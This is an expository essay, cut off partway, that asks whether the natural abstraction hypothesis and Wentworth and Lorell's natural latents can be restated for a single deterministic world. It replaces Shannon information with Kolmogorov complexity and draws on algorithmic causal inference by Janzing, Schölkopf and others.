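# Natural abstraction without probabilities: defining shared information and summaries by shortest programs

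## Why a single deterministic world needs a different measure of information

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is the conjecture that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same summaries of the world (tree, temperature, water bottle) because the world repeats some information in many places and scrambles the rest. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the hypothesis, describes these summaries as fairly low-dimensional and useful for prediction.

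People who work on the natural abstraction hypothesis usually state it in terms of Shannon information, which is defined using a probability distribution over possible outcomes. A deterministic world has only one history, with no probabilities attached. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, measures the information in a single object without a distribution over alternatives. The question is how much of the hypothesis still holds when information is defined this way.

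### The argument from distance

Physical things act directly only on their neighbours, so their influence on a distant place has to cross every layer in between. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth pictures nested surfaces around some chunk of the world. Each surface is a Markov blanket, meaning a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. *The Telephone Theorem*, the post that sets out the central result, compares the layers to players in the party game who whisper a message down a line, each garbling it a little. Over enough layers, any information that is not passed on perfectly is lost completely. For a turning gear, the speed of rotation gets through, but the rattling of individual bits of metal does not. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers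 are enough to summarise its position for someone across the room.

Information that reaches distant places tends to reach many of them. Two people watching opposite teeth of the gear can both work out its speed of rotation, but neither learns much else about the other's tooth. An agent that wants to predict or influence distant things can use only the quantities that survive over distance, so agents with quite different eyes and brains should end up tracking the same ones. Wentworth adds an argument from language. A baby learns "apple" from one or two examples, although by his rough count there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Babies must therefore begin with strong expectations about which groupings deserve a word. That seems right, but the expectations could come from a brain that all human babies share, in which case they would be weak evidence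 of what a different kind of mind would pick out.

### Entropy when only one thing can happen

The entropy of a random variable X, a quantity that takes value x with probability p(x), is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x)

with logarithms to base two, so that the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one saves by describing two variables together:

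I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

If two newspapers print the result of the same fair coin toss, each printed result has 1 bit of entropy and so does the pair, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

If all the probability is on the actual world, the actual pair (x, y) has probability 1 and every other pair has probability 0. The only term that could contribute to H(X,Y) is 1 · log 1, which is 0, and the same goes for H(X) and H(Y). So I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 0. Two newspapers with word-for-word identical front pages share no information on this measure, and neither do two chunks of the same gear.

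Mutual information measures how far one thing narrows down the possibilities for another, so it is correctly zero when there is only one possibility. The argument from distance uses the same measure, so it fails too. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* begins with random variables M₀, M₁, M₂, ... that share a given distribution P and form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. A lemma then shows that no information about M₀ is lost from M₁ to M₂, meaning I(M₁;M₀) = I(M₂;M₀), exactly when every pair of messages m₁ and m₂ that can occur together leads to the same probabilities for M₀. If one history has all the probability, the mutual information is zero throughout the chain, and the condition holds trivially at every step because both messages give M₀'s actual value probability 1.

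Kolmogorov made a milder version of the same complaint about Shannon's measure. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) quotes him as content to apply probabilities to a stream of congratulatory telegrams, which provides many messages to average over. He could not see how to apply them to the information in a single novel, such as *War and Peace*, or in its translation relative to the original.

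### Filan's question to Wentworth

In 2022, Wentworth told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that his formulation was all about probabilistic independence. Filan replied that he believes physics is deterministic (he holds the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics) and asked how the theory applies to a deterministic world.

Wentworth first appealed to chaos. On an ideal billiard table, each collision roughly doubles any error in the angle of a ball, so the slightest uncertainty about the starting positions soon becomes complete uncertainty about where the balls are. Filan pointed out that chaos only amplifies existing uncertainty, and asked why anything inside a deterministic universe would be uncertain to begin with. Wentworth answered that measuring tools are coarse. The lines on a ruler are only so close together, and nobody can see whether a ball has moved by a nanometre.

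Filan tried again, asking where anything merges if, as in many-worlds quantum mechanics, two different states always evolve into two different states. Wentworth agreed about the evolution but said the merging happens in the step from the state of the table to what a person observes of it. Many states look the same to the person even though no two of them have the same future.

Wentworth remarked that the mutual information between Filan and the balls is small, and Filan asked what that could mean in a deterministic world. Wentworth answered that Filan could guess where the balls are, someone else could measure their positions to the nanometre, and one could compute a mutual information from how well the guesses match, provided the guesses are coherent enough to imply probabilities. Filan fully believed that this would happen, but he still did not understand how it could in a world without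 randomness.

Wentworth's remaining answers were about how much information a small system can hold about a larger one. In a simple chaotic system, the ten leading bits of the state depend on more and more bits of the starting state over time, but ten bits can hold only limited information about a hundred bits. The same limit applies to what a person can encode about the universe. Filan consists of some moles of atoms (thousands, by the transcript's correction) and everything else consists of vastly more, so Filan's atoms cannot encode the state of the rest "unless there's some extremely simple structure in all the rest of the universe". Filan asked whether the universe had started in a low-entropy state and whether that would make it easy to encode. Wentworth did not know of such a result.

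The guess-and-measure procedure assumes a lot about the observer. It needs a person who guesses, a coarse instrument for that person, a finer one for the checker, and a run of real or imagined trials to average over. Replacing the ruler with a microscope changes the mutual information, even though the table is the same. This won't trouble a Bayesian, for whom probabilities describe somebody's knowledge anyway. It is more awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose appeal is that the summaries come from the world and different observers merely find them. *Abstractions are not Natural* refers readers to another post whose title, "Natural abstractions are observer-dependent", states this objection.

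The argument about room is different because it needs no probabilities. It still involves a person, but it only compares the number of bits needed to write a state down with the number the person has space for. The exception that Wentworth allows, simple structure in the rest of the universe, is also a claim about description length. In these terms, Filan's last question becomes the definite question of whether the universe's starting state has a short description.

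### Natural latents with probabilities

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell keeps the probabilities and defines a summary exactly, so it sets the standard for any replacement. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable pieces of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden quantities, or latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

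The answer is that her latent Λ must meet two conditions, and a latent that meets both is a natural latent.

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Given the summary, the pieces share no further information.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each piece. Anyone who has one piece can recover the summary from it, with at most ε bits of doubt.

Here H(Λ | X) = H(Λ,X) − H(X) is the entropy that remains in Λ once X is known, and ε is the slack, which is zero in the exact case. Mediation may also have slack, which is the mutual information I(X₁;X₂|Λ) that remains between the pieces given the summary. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Every reasonably large chunk yields nearly the same temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

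The uniqueness result follows from a single inequality. Suppose that Λ satisfies mediation and that some other latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. For two pieces, it also follows from ordinary entropy inequalities. With Λ given throughout, the uncertainty about Λ′ splits into the part that X₁ removes and the part that remains once X₁ is known.

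1. The part that X₁ leaves is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), which is at most ε_red.
2. The part that X₁ removes is information that X₁ shares with Λ′, so it is no more than X₁ shares with Λ′ and X₂ together.
3. That joint share is what X₁ shares with X₂, which is ε_med, plus whatever Λ′ adds once X₂ is known. The addition cannot exceed H(Λ′ | X₂), again at most ε_red.

Summing gives the bound. Two natural latents over the same pieces each satisfy both conditions, so each determines the other, and the natural latent is unique in that sense.

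The guarantee also requires redundancy. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because either one trivially mediates between the two. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to determine it from either piece alone.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the bound for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, in effect the majority side, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. The two medians agree unless the bias is close to one half, and someone who has seen only the second batch has on average about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The bound is this small because the example is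 a favorable one. Natural latents do not always exist, and an exact one exists only when the pieces are independent given some quantity that one can compute from each of them.

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob already share a distribution over the observables. If that distribution puts all its weight on what actually happens, the theorem remains true but becomes useless. Every entropy of the observables is then zero, so any latent that passes the redundancy test is a constant, and the temperature of the gas carries no more information than a blank page.

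### The information in one string

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that looks only at the object. Fix a universal computer U, the reference machine, and define

K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, illustrates this with two strings of 64 binary digits. One repeats 01 throughout, so "32 repetitions of '01'" describes it completely. The other looks like a record of coin tosses and presumably has no description shorter than itself. The contrast grows with length. A program that prints 10,000 ones needs about 13 bits to specify the number 10,000, plus a fixed overhead. A program for the first n digits of π likewise needs only about log n bits. Most strings have no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Grünwald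 and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, put the fraction of n-bit strings with K(x) < n − k at less than 2⁻ᵏ, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

There is only one π, so it would be strange to ask for a probability distribution over what its digits might have been. Wentworth conceded to Filan that the probabilistic framework does not handle mathematical abstractions such as groups at all. Program length at least gives such objects a definite amount of information.

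Conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y as free input. If x is y written backwards, K(x|y) is a small constant, however long y may be. Algorithmic mutual information then copies Shannon's formula, with single strings in place of random variables:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

Suppose we toss a coin 3,000 times and cut the record into three blocks r, a and b of 1,000 bits each. Let x be r followed by a, and let y be r followed by b. Almost certainly, K(x) and K(y) are each about 2,000. A program that outputs both strings has to include r only once, so K(x,y) is about 3,000 and I(x:y) is about 1,000, the length of the common block. The coin only supplies strings without a pattern, and the definition doesn't depend on how the strings were produced.

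The *chain rule* is the identity K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), which holds with logarithmic precision, meaning up to a term proportional to the logarithm of the lengths involved. In the example, 3,000 = 2,000 + 1,000. One direction is easy to prove, because a program for x followed by a program that turns x into y prints the pair. The other direction is surprising, because it means no program for the pair can be much shorter than the shortest two such programs combined. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin proved it essentially by counting.

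Suppose K(x,y) = m. Fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ pairs have complexity m or less. Suppose about 2ᵏ of those pairs begin with x. Given x, one can identify y by its position in the list of pairs that begin with x, which takes about k bits. Because the total number of pairs is limited, at most about 2ᵐ⁻ᵏ strings can begin that many of the pairs, so one can identify x by its position among those strings, which takes about m − k bits. The two lengths add up to m, plus logarithmic terms for stating m and k.

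*Symmetry of information* follows directly. Since one can split K(x,y) in either order,

I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y) = K(y) − K(y|x)

with the same precision. Let y be 10,000 coin tosses and x the first 1,000 of them. Given y, nearly the whole of x comes free, a saving of 1,000 bits. Given x, one still needs 9,000 bits for y, and the saving is again 1,000. A page says as much about its book as the book says about the page.

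Algorithmic mutual information is also never negative, apart from the usual small error. Shannon's quantity is never negative on average, but a particular observation can give a negative value. Suppose X is always 1 unless a rare event occurs, with probability 1 in 100, in which case X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who sees the rare event goes from near-certainty about X to one bit of uncertainty, so the observation provides about −0.95 bits of information.

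All these numbers seem to depend on the machine U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines, the values of K differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Whether this constant makes the measure depend on the observer again is a separate question. No program can compute K in general, which is also a separate issue.

### How the two theories fit together

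A new measure of information would be of little use if it disagreed with the old one wherever the old one works. It does not. Let P be a distribution that some program can compute, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Then

0 ≤ E[K(x)] − H(X) ≤ K(P) + O(1)

where E is the average under P and O(1) is a constant. The left side holds because shortest programs form a code, and by Shannon's coding theorem no code beats the entropy on average. The right side holds because anyone with a program for P can construct Shannon's near-optimal code from it, so K(x) is never much more than K(P) plus the length of x in that code.

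For independent draws, the gap between average complexity and entropy becomes negligible per draw as the number of draws grows. A program for the distribution of n tosses needs only n and the bias, which take roughly log n bits, while the entropy grows in proportion to n. For 10,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 4,690 bits, and the average complexity exceeds it by some small multiple of 13 bits. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) states that, with probability close to 1, a single sequence of n independent draws has complexity n·H plus a term that grows more slowly than n, where H is the entropy of one draw.

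If the one-history distribution P puts all its weight on a complicated string x, then H = 0 while the average complexity is K(x). Grünwald and Vitányi point out in the 2004 survey that this does not break the theorem, because one can reconstruct x from P, so K(P) is at least about K(x). The description of P contains the information in x, but Shannon entropy does not count that description.

Mutual information obeys a similar pair of bounds, again up to constants:

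I(X;Y) − K(P) ≤ E[I(x:y)] ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(P)

The proof replaces each of the three complexities in I(x:y) with the corresponding entropy. The average of each complexity can exceed that entropy by up to K(P). The excess in the joint term lowers the average of I(x:y) by up to K(P), and the excesses in the two single terms raise it by up to 2K(P). Two examples, which follow from the definitions, illustrate these bounds. In both, r is a fixed n-bit string without any pattern, so K(P) is about n.

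For the left side, let X be a uniformly random n-bit string and let Y be X with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. Anyone who knows the distribution knows r and can compute Y from X, so I(X;Y) = n. Without r, describing a typical x and y takes n bits each and 2n bits together, because the pair also determines r. The n bits that Shannon's measure counts are therefore shared only given r, and I(x:y) is about 0, which is I(X;Y) − K(P).

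Suppose X and Y both always equal a fixed string r, whose shortest program is about n bits long. Their Shannon mutual information I(X;Y) is 0 because nothing varies, while the algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) of their values is about n bits. The algorithmic measure therefore captures the information that two identical copies of a long text share.

That example needs only one K(P) term, not two, and one is always enough up to logarithmic precision. The information x shares with y is at most what it shares with y and P together. That is at most K(P) plus the information x and y share given P, and this second term averages to I(X;Y). Grünwald and Vitányi prove the last equality, up to a constant, as a separate lemma. It is probably the neatest statement of how the two theories relate, since it shows that Shannon's mutual information is the average algorithmic mutual information when the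 distribution is given.

Beyond these theorems about averages, Daniel Hammer, Andrei Romashchenko, Alexander Shen and Nikolai Vereshchagin proved a result about the laws that the two measures obey. *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) states that a linear inequality between the entropies of several variables and of their combinations holds for all distributions if and only if the same inequality, with K in place of H, holds for all strings up to a term proportional to log n, where n is the total length of the strings. To get from strings to distributions, one replaces each variable with many independent draws and divides the inequality by their number, so the logarithmic term vanishes as the number grows. The converse is harder and requires constructing random variables from given strings. *Inequalities for entropies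 and dimensions* (2022) adds that the same inequalities remain valid if programs may consult an oracle, a fixed set of strings that they can query and that doesn't count toward their length.

The theorem covers only inequalities that hold without premises. Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung found a conditional one in 1997: if I(A;B) and I(A;B|C) are both exactly zero, then I(C;D) is at most I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B). For strings, "exactly zero" has no meaning because K is defined only up to a constant, so the premises can require only that both quantities be at most logarithmic. Kaced and Romashchenko construct strings that satisfy both premises in that sense but violate the conclusion by an amount proportional to n. Other conditional inequalities do carry over, but with an error of order √(n log n) instead of the hoped-for log n.

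Replacing entropy (H) with Kolmogorov complexity (K) is not enough to carry a theorem about exact independence over to program lengths. The uniqueness bound for natural latents does hold for program lengths, up to a logarithmic term, because it is an unconditional linear inequality with its slack terms as ordinary summands.

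## Two matching texts: dependence between single objects without probabilities

A teacher who receives the same essay from two pupils concludes that one copied from the other, or that both copied from a third text. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) formalizes this inference as a theory of dependence between single objects. The theory replaces Shannon's mutual information with algorithmic mutual information, which needs no probability distribution over the essays the pupils might have written.

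Their basic example is a pair of identical strings, x = y, each n bits long. If each pair of corresponding bits is a separate draw from one distribution over pairs of bits, then with n = 1,000 a statistician has a thousand draws that all agree and can reject independence with great confidence. If the two whole strings are instead a single draw, the sample size is one, and the distribution may well put all its weight on this pair. In that case the strings count as independent, like the identical newspapers in the previous section, and their match needs no statistical explanation.

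Algorithmic mutual information is the same in both situations, because two copies of x share about K(x) bits however they arose. Janzing and Schölkopf infer a causal link in both cases. If the digits are separate draws, the link is between each digit of x and its partner in y. If each string is a single draw, the link is between the two machines that produced the strings, perhaps because the same engineer designed both.

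### Two people who write down π

Long matching strings don't always need such an explanation. Imagine that two people each have to write down 1,000 binary digits, and both write 1100100100001111110… These are the binary digits of π, which each person could easily have thought of using without talking to the other.

Algorithmic mutual information gives the right answer here too. The two strings again share about K(x) bits, but for the digits of π that is very little, even if a million of them match. Evidence of a common source therefore depends on how hard the matching part is to describe, rather than on its length. Steudel and Ay (2010) make the same point in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* with the example of two carpets that have the same pattern. If the pattern is complex enough, one suspects that the same company made both.

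Janzing and Schölkopf's general principle is that if I(x:y) is significantly greater than zero, then x and y have a common past, meaning that x influenced y, y influenced x, or something else influenced both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the same three explanations for statistical dependence in 1956. How many bits count as "significant" depends on the context, like the cutoff of a statistical test, so they don't fix a threshold. The principle also covers matches that nobody could feasibly detect, such as the one between a text and its encrypted copy.

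### The algorithmic Markov condition

With more than two objects, we want to know which are linked directly. A causal graph has a node for each object and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. An object's direct causes are its parents, and the objects that can be reached from it by following arrows are its descendants. If two clerks copy the same letter and each makes mistakes, the letter is the parent of both copies. Someone who has the letter learns nothing about one clerk's mistakes from the other's copy.

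The algorithmic Markov condition generalises this. Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe the objects, and let paⱼ* be the shortest program that prints all the parents of xⱼ. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that three ways of writing the condition are equivalent, up to constants:

- Recursive form: K(x₁,…,xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*). The shortest way to describe everything is to describe how each object comes from its direct causes.
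- Local form: I(xⱼ : ndⱼ | paⱼ*) = 0, where ndⱼ stands for all the objects that are not descendants of xⱼ. Given its parents, an object shares no further information with them.
- Global form: I(S:T | R*) = 0 for any sets of objects S, T and R such that R blocks every path between S and T.

A path is blocked if it passes through a node in R, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that node. It is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a node and neither that node nor anything downstream of it is in R. Conditioning on the shortest program for the parents, rather than on the parents themselves, gives neater equations and changes the values only by a logarithmic term.

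The coin-toss example from the previous section shows how to test a graph. In that example, x is a common block r followed by a block a, and y is r followed by a block b, with 1,000 patternless bits in each block. If r is the parent of x and y, the recursive sum is 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 bits, which matches K(r,x,y). A graph with no arrows gives 1,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 bits, which is 2,000 too many because it counts r three times.

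Janzing and Schölkopf derive the global form from the recursive form by constructing a probability distribution. They give each string xⱼ the weight 2 to the power −K(xⱼ | paⱼ*). Programs that mark their own end satisfy the Kraft inequality, so these weights add up to at most 1 and can be rescaled into probabilities. This distribution factors along the graph, and the logarithms of its probabilities give back the complexity of every subset of the strings. The independences then follow from the known theorem for random variables. The probabilities in this proof come from program lengths and involve no assumption about how the strings arose.

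The other two steps are shorter. The global form contains the local one because an object's parents block every path to its non-descendants. To get back to the recursive form, we remove the objects one at a time, starting with those that have no effects, and apply the chain rule each time. The errors stay small when the number of strings is fixed. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) shows that the usual rules for combining independence statements hold for strings, with losses proportional to the logarithm of their total length.

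The condition cannot always determine which way an arrow points. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, attribute this to the symmetry of information. K(x) + K(y|x*) equals K(y) + K(x|y*), so "x causes y" and "y causes x" fit equally well. To find the direction, Janzing and Schölkopf add a postulate about the distributions of cause and effect, which brings probabilities back. The natural abstraction hypothesis mostly doesn't need the direction, because the condition is the same whether r causes both x and y or sits between them in a chain. In both cases x and y must share nothing once r is given, which is the mediation condition for a summary. Wentworth and Lorell draw their latents with the same kind of graph.

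### Where the independence comes from

The Markov condition is only as credible as the reasons for believing it. Janzing and Schölkopf derive it from a model in which a short program computes every object:

xⱼ = qⱼ(paⱼ, nⱼ)

Here qⱼ is a program of constant length, and nⱼ is an extra input containing the details of xⱼ that do not come from its parents. They assume that the inputs are jointly independent, meaning that no input shares information with the others taken together. In this model, nⱼ replaces the random noise of a statistical model. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) concludes from this substitution that "causality is not intrinsically bound to statistics".

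The proof adds each input to the graph as an object with an arrow to the string it helps to produce. A short program now computes each xⱼ from its parents, so nothing else can add information about it. Each input nⱼ has no parents, and all its non-descendants can be computed from the other inputs, which share no information with it. The enlarged graph therefore satisfies the local form, which implies the global one. In that graph, the original parents of xⱼ still block every path from xⱼ to its original non-descendants, so the condition holds for the original graph too.

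The result takes three lines to derive for a single common cause r. Let x = q₁(r, n₁) and y = q₂(r, n₂), where r, n₁ and n₂ are jointly independent.

1. By the chain rule, I(n₁ : n₂, r) = I(n₁ : r) + I(n₁ : n₂ | r).
2. The left side is zero by assumption and neither term on the right can be negative, so I(n₁ : n₂ | r) is zero.
3. Given r, a short program computes x from n₁ and another computes y from n₂. Separate computations cannot create shared information, so I(x:y | r) is zero as well, all to logarithmic precision.

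So a common cause with independent inputs always mediates, but it need not satisfy the redundancy condition. Let x be r with its bits flipped wherever n₁ has a 1, and let y be r with its bits flipped wherever n₂ has a 1. Neither x nor y alone contains any information about r, and I(x:y) = 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 0. We can use a causal graph to decide where to look for a summary, but the cause it identifies may be impossible to recover from its effects.

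The argument assumes that the inputs are independent, and it fails without that assumption. If the same complicated program produces two strings, they share information even though neither influenced the other. In that case, Janzing and Schölkopf would add another causal link to the graph to explain why the programs match. They point out that it would be circular to justify the independence assumption by the principle that dependent things have a common past, because they derived that principle from the assumption. They therefore accept independence as a first principle.

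Leonid Levin's work explains why independence has to be assumed at the start. *Forbidden Information* notes that random processes and deterministic computations both preserve independence. Two strings that start independent stay independent as long as nothing passes between them, but no theorem guarantees that they start independent. Levin has a postulate for mathematical and physical strings, which *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) states as an inequality. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines one string and k-bit instructions locate another in the physical world, the two share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) compares this postulate to Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every effective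 procedure. Both concern more than mathematics, so nobody can prove either.

Assuming independence rules out contrived coincidences, as probability does elsewhere. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) gives an example from the study of anomalies. An unremarkable cause does not normally have a very unusual effect, but somebody who knows the mechanism could pick an ordinary-looking input because it leads to an extreme output. A statistician would call such an input improbable. In the algorithmic version, the input shares information with the mechanism, which the postulate forbids unless a causal link explains it.

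This is enough to derive something like the second law of thermodynamics for the kind of world that Filan described to Wentworth, where different states always evolve into different states. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, take a starting state s and a one-to-one law D, and assume that they share no information. Knowing D then doesn't shorten the description of s, so K(s) = K(s|D*). Given D, one can compute s from D(s) and D(s) from s, so K(s|D*) = K(D(s)|D*), which is at most K(D(s)). The later state is therefore at least as complex as the earlier one, up to a constant.

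Janzing and colleagues also mention a result of Wojciech Zurek's that leads to a problem for the whole approach. If the starting state and the law are both simple, describing the state after t steps mostly means stating t, so complexity grows only logarithmically with t. It follows that if the universe began in a simple state and follows simple deterministic laws, a program can print any object by running the laws from the beginning and copying out the right region. About 800 bits can specify a time and place in the observable universe to the nearest Planck unit, the smallest scale in common use in physics. The whole program, including the laws, the starting state and the size of the region, may still be far shorter than the text of a newspaper.

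Two identical newspapers would then share at most that many bits, however long they were, and every text in the world would be like the digits of π. No two objects could violate any independence condition by more than the same small amount. This is nearly as trivial as the result the point mass produced.

The approach therefore needs a world with plenty of detail that has no short description. This detail could come from a complicated starting state, from genuine randomness, or, on the many-worlds view, from the choice of one branch, since a single branch can have a long description even if all the branches together have a short one. Alternatively, the approach could count only programs that finish in a reasonable time, which excludes simulating the universe. The first three are facts about the world and not about an observer, so they are compatible with the hypothesis, but it does depend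 on them.

The model also assumes that a computer can simulate every causal mechanism. It is mathematically possible for a string y to encode the complexity of x, which no program can compute in general, but Janzing and Schölkopf find it hard to believe that a real mechanism could produce such a pair. They concede that quantum physics is a harder case, because some rules of causal inference fail when the hidden common cause is a quantum state.

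### Two human genomes

The genetic sequences of two unrelated people are extremely similar, so I(s₁:s₂) is large. The principle of the common past then implies a causal link between them, which is correct because all humans have common ancestors. But this link doesn't show whether the two people are cousins. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore introduce a string h, a code adapted to human DNA so that a typical human genome has the shortest possible description given h. The sequences of unrelated people share at least about K(h) bits without conditioning on h, but few once h is given. A large I(s₁:s₂|h) therefore suggests a closer relationship.

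Suppose h has a million bits and each person adds 10,000 bits, of which siblings have 5,000 in common. Strangers then share 1,000,000 bits and siblings share 1,005,000, only 0.5% more. Given h, siblings share 5,000 bits and strangers share none.

Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that causality is relative to background information. They note that the same is true in statistics, though less obviously. Whether height and income are related depends on whether one considers only people of a particular age, and researchers decide this when they choose the population, before they calculate anything.

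It may look as if the observer has returned, since somebody has to choose h just as somebody had to choose the ruler in Wentworth's answer to Filan. The choice matters less than it seems. By the chain rule,

I(x:y) − I(x:y|w) = I(x:w) − I(x:w|y)

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and K(w), so learning w changes the shared information by at most K(w) bits, to logarithmic precision. Two observers with backgrounds v and w therefore disagree about any pair of objects by at most K(v|w) + K(w|v) bits, which means that observers with similar knowledge nearly agree. A geneticist and a mind that has never encountered DNA may differ by a million bits, because the geneticist leaves out h as already familiar. To the newcomer, h is the interesting discovery, since it recurs in every human genome, and it is a good candidate for the abstraction "human".

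### Three or more strings

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about information that the world repeats in many places, so pairs are not enough. Steudel and Ay asked when a set of observations must have a source that reaches many of them at once. For n strings and a whole number c smaller than n, one calculates

(1/c) · Σ K(sᵢ) − K(s₁,…,sₙ)

If the result is clearly positive, at least c + 1 of the strings have a common ancestor, possibly one of the strings themselves, in every causal graph that fits them. This is roughly because, if no independent input reaches more than c strings, adding up the lengths of the separate descriptions counts each input at most c times, so the sum is at most c times the length of the joint description.

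For three copies of a patternless 1,000-bit string and c = 2, the result is 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 bits, so all three must have a common ancestor. Steudel and Ay also show that such ancestors carry at least c/(n − c) times the result in information about the strings. In this example, the bound is 2 × 500 = 1,000 bits, the entire string.

Their contrasting example is parity. Let p₁ and p₂ be independent strings of 1,000 bits, and let p₃ have a 1 wherever they differ. Any two of the three strings are independent, but together they determine the third. This relation can arise without a source that reaches all three strings, which Steudel and Ay found "somewhat surprising". Suppose each pair of strings shares a hidden parent string, the three parents are independent, and each visible string has a 1 wherever its two parents differ. Each parent then contributes to exactly two visible strings and cancels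 out when the three are combined, which produces the parity relation.

The test can also miss a common source. Suppose three strings each consist of the same 1,000-bit block r and 1,000 bits of their own. For c = 2, the result is 3,000 − 4,000 = −1,000, so the test doesn't establish a source common to all three, even though they all contain r.

Another approach is to extend mutual information itself to three strings. The information that x and y share, less what they still share given z, ought to be the amount common to all three:

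I(x:y:z) = I(x:y) − I(x:y|z)

The values for these examples follow directly from the definitions. The last case combines two of the others, so each string is the common block r followed by one of the parity strings.

| Three strings | Sum of separate K | Joint K | Steudel and Ay's test, c = 2 | I(x:y:z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 3,000 | 1,000 | +500 | 1,000 |
| Common block plus own bits | 6,000 | 4,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
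| Parity | 3,000 | 2,000 | −500 | −1,000 |
| Common block plus parity | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The three-way quantity detects the common block that the test missed. But it is negative for parity, because x and y share no information until z is known, and then they share 1,000 bits. A negative number cannot be the amount of information that three strings have in common. The last row is worse for the hypothesis, because all three strings contain the same 1,000 bits, yet the parity relation cancels them and the total is zero.

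Lang, Baudot and colleagues (2022), in *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy*, define these quantities for any number of strings and prove that they add up like the regions of a Venn diagram, up to a constant. The quantities' averages are close to the corresponding Shannon quantities when the distribution has a short description. However, the constant depends on the number of strings, and the paper's bound on it at least doubles with each string that enters the quantity. At thirty strings, the doubling alone contributes a factor of about a billion, and Lang and colleagues did not see how to improve this bound.

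Lang, de Mulatier and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Markov Random Fields*, remark that for Kolmogorov complexity the meaning of the higher-order terms "is not yet clear". For example, the zero in the last row does not reveal the block that all three strings contain. To show that several strings repeat the same information, one has to produce a string such as r and check that a short program can obtain it from each of them.

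## Two agents naming a drink: natural latents defined by shortest programs

*A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proposes conditions that such a string should meet. They are the two conditions for a natural latent, mediation and redundancy, stated in terms of program length instead of probability.

Their post begins with a puzzle in which a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink on someone else's table and asks for one. The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing on the menu, and the customer says yes. The customer then gets the drink they expected.

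Both people in the story are Solomonoff inductors, or idealised predictors. Each one considers every algorithm that assigns probabilities to future data, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as data come in. *Solomonoff induction*, an introduction to the method, notes that it would take infinite computing power. Most important for the puzzle, both agents look for short descriptions of what they see.

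Pointing twice gives someone far too little data to learn a category from scratch. If the bartender sorts drinks by alcohol content and the customer sorts them by colour, the customer might ask for another blue drink and get a pink one that is equally strong. The usual theory of shortest descriptions doesn't help much here, because it compares the lengths of whole programs and ignores their internal structure. A category is only one part of a description, the part that several drinks share. So we want to know when two agents who compress the same data well must also divide their descriptions in the same place.

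### Dividing a description in two

Let the strings x₁, …, xₙ describe n drinks. An agent encodes them as one string Λ for all the drinks and a separate string φᵢ for each drink, so that the reference machine computes xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. Λ is meant to hold what the drinks have in common, and φᵢ is meant to hold the details of drink i, such as the positions of its bubbles. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent over the strings if it passes two tests.

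- Mediation: the total length of Λ, φ₁, …, φₙ is within ε bits of the shortest input of this form that produces every xᵢ.
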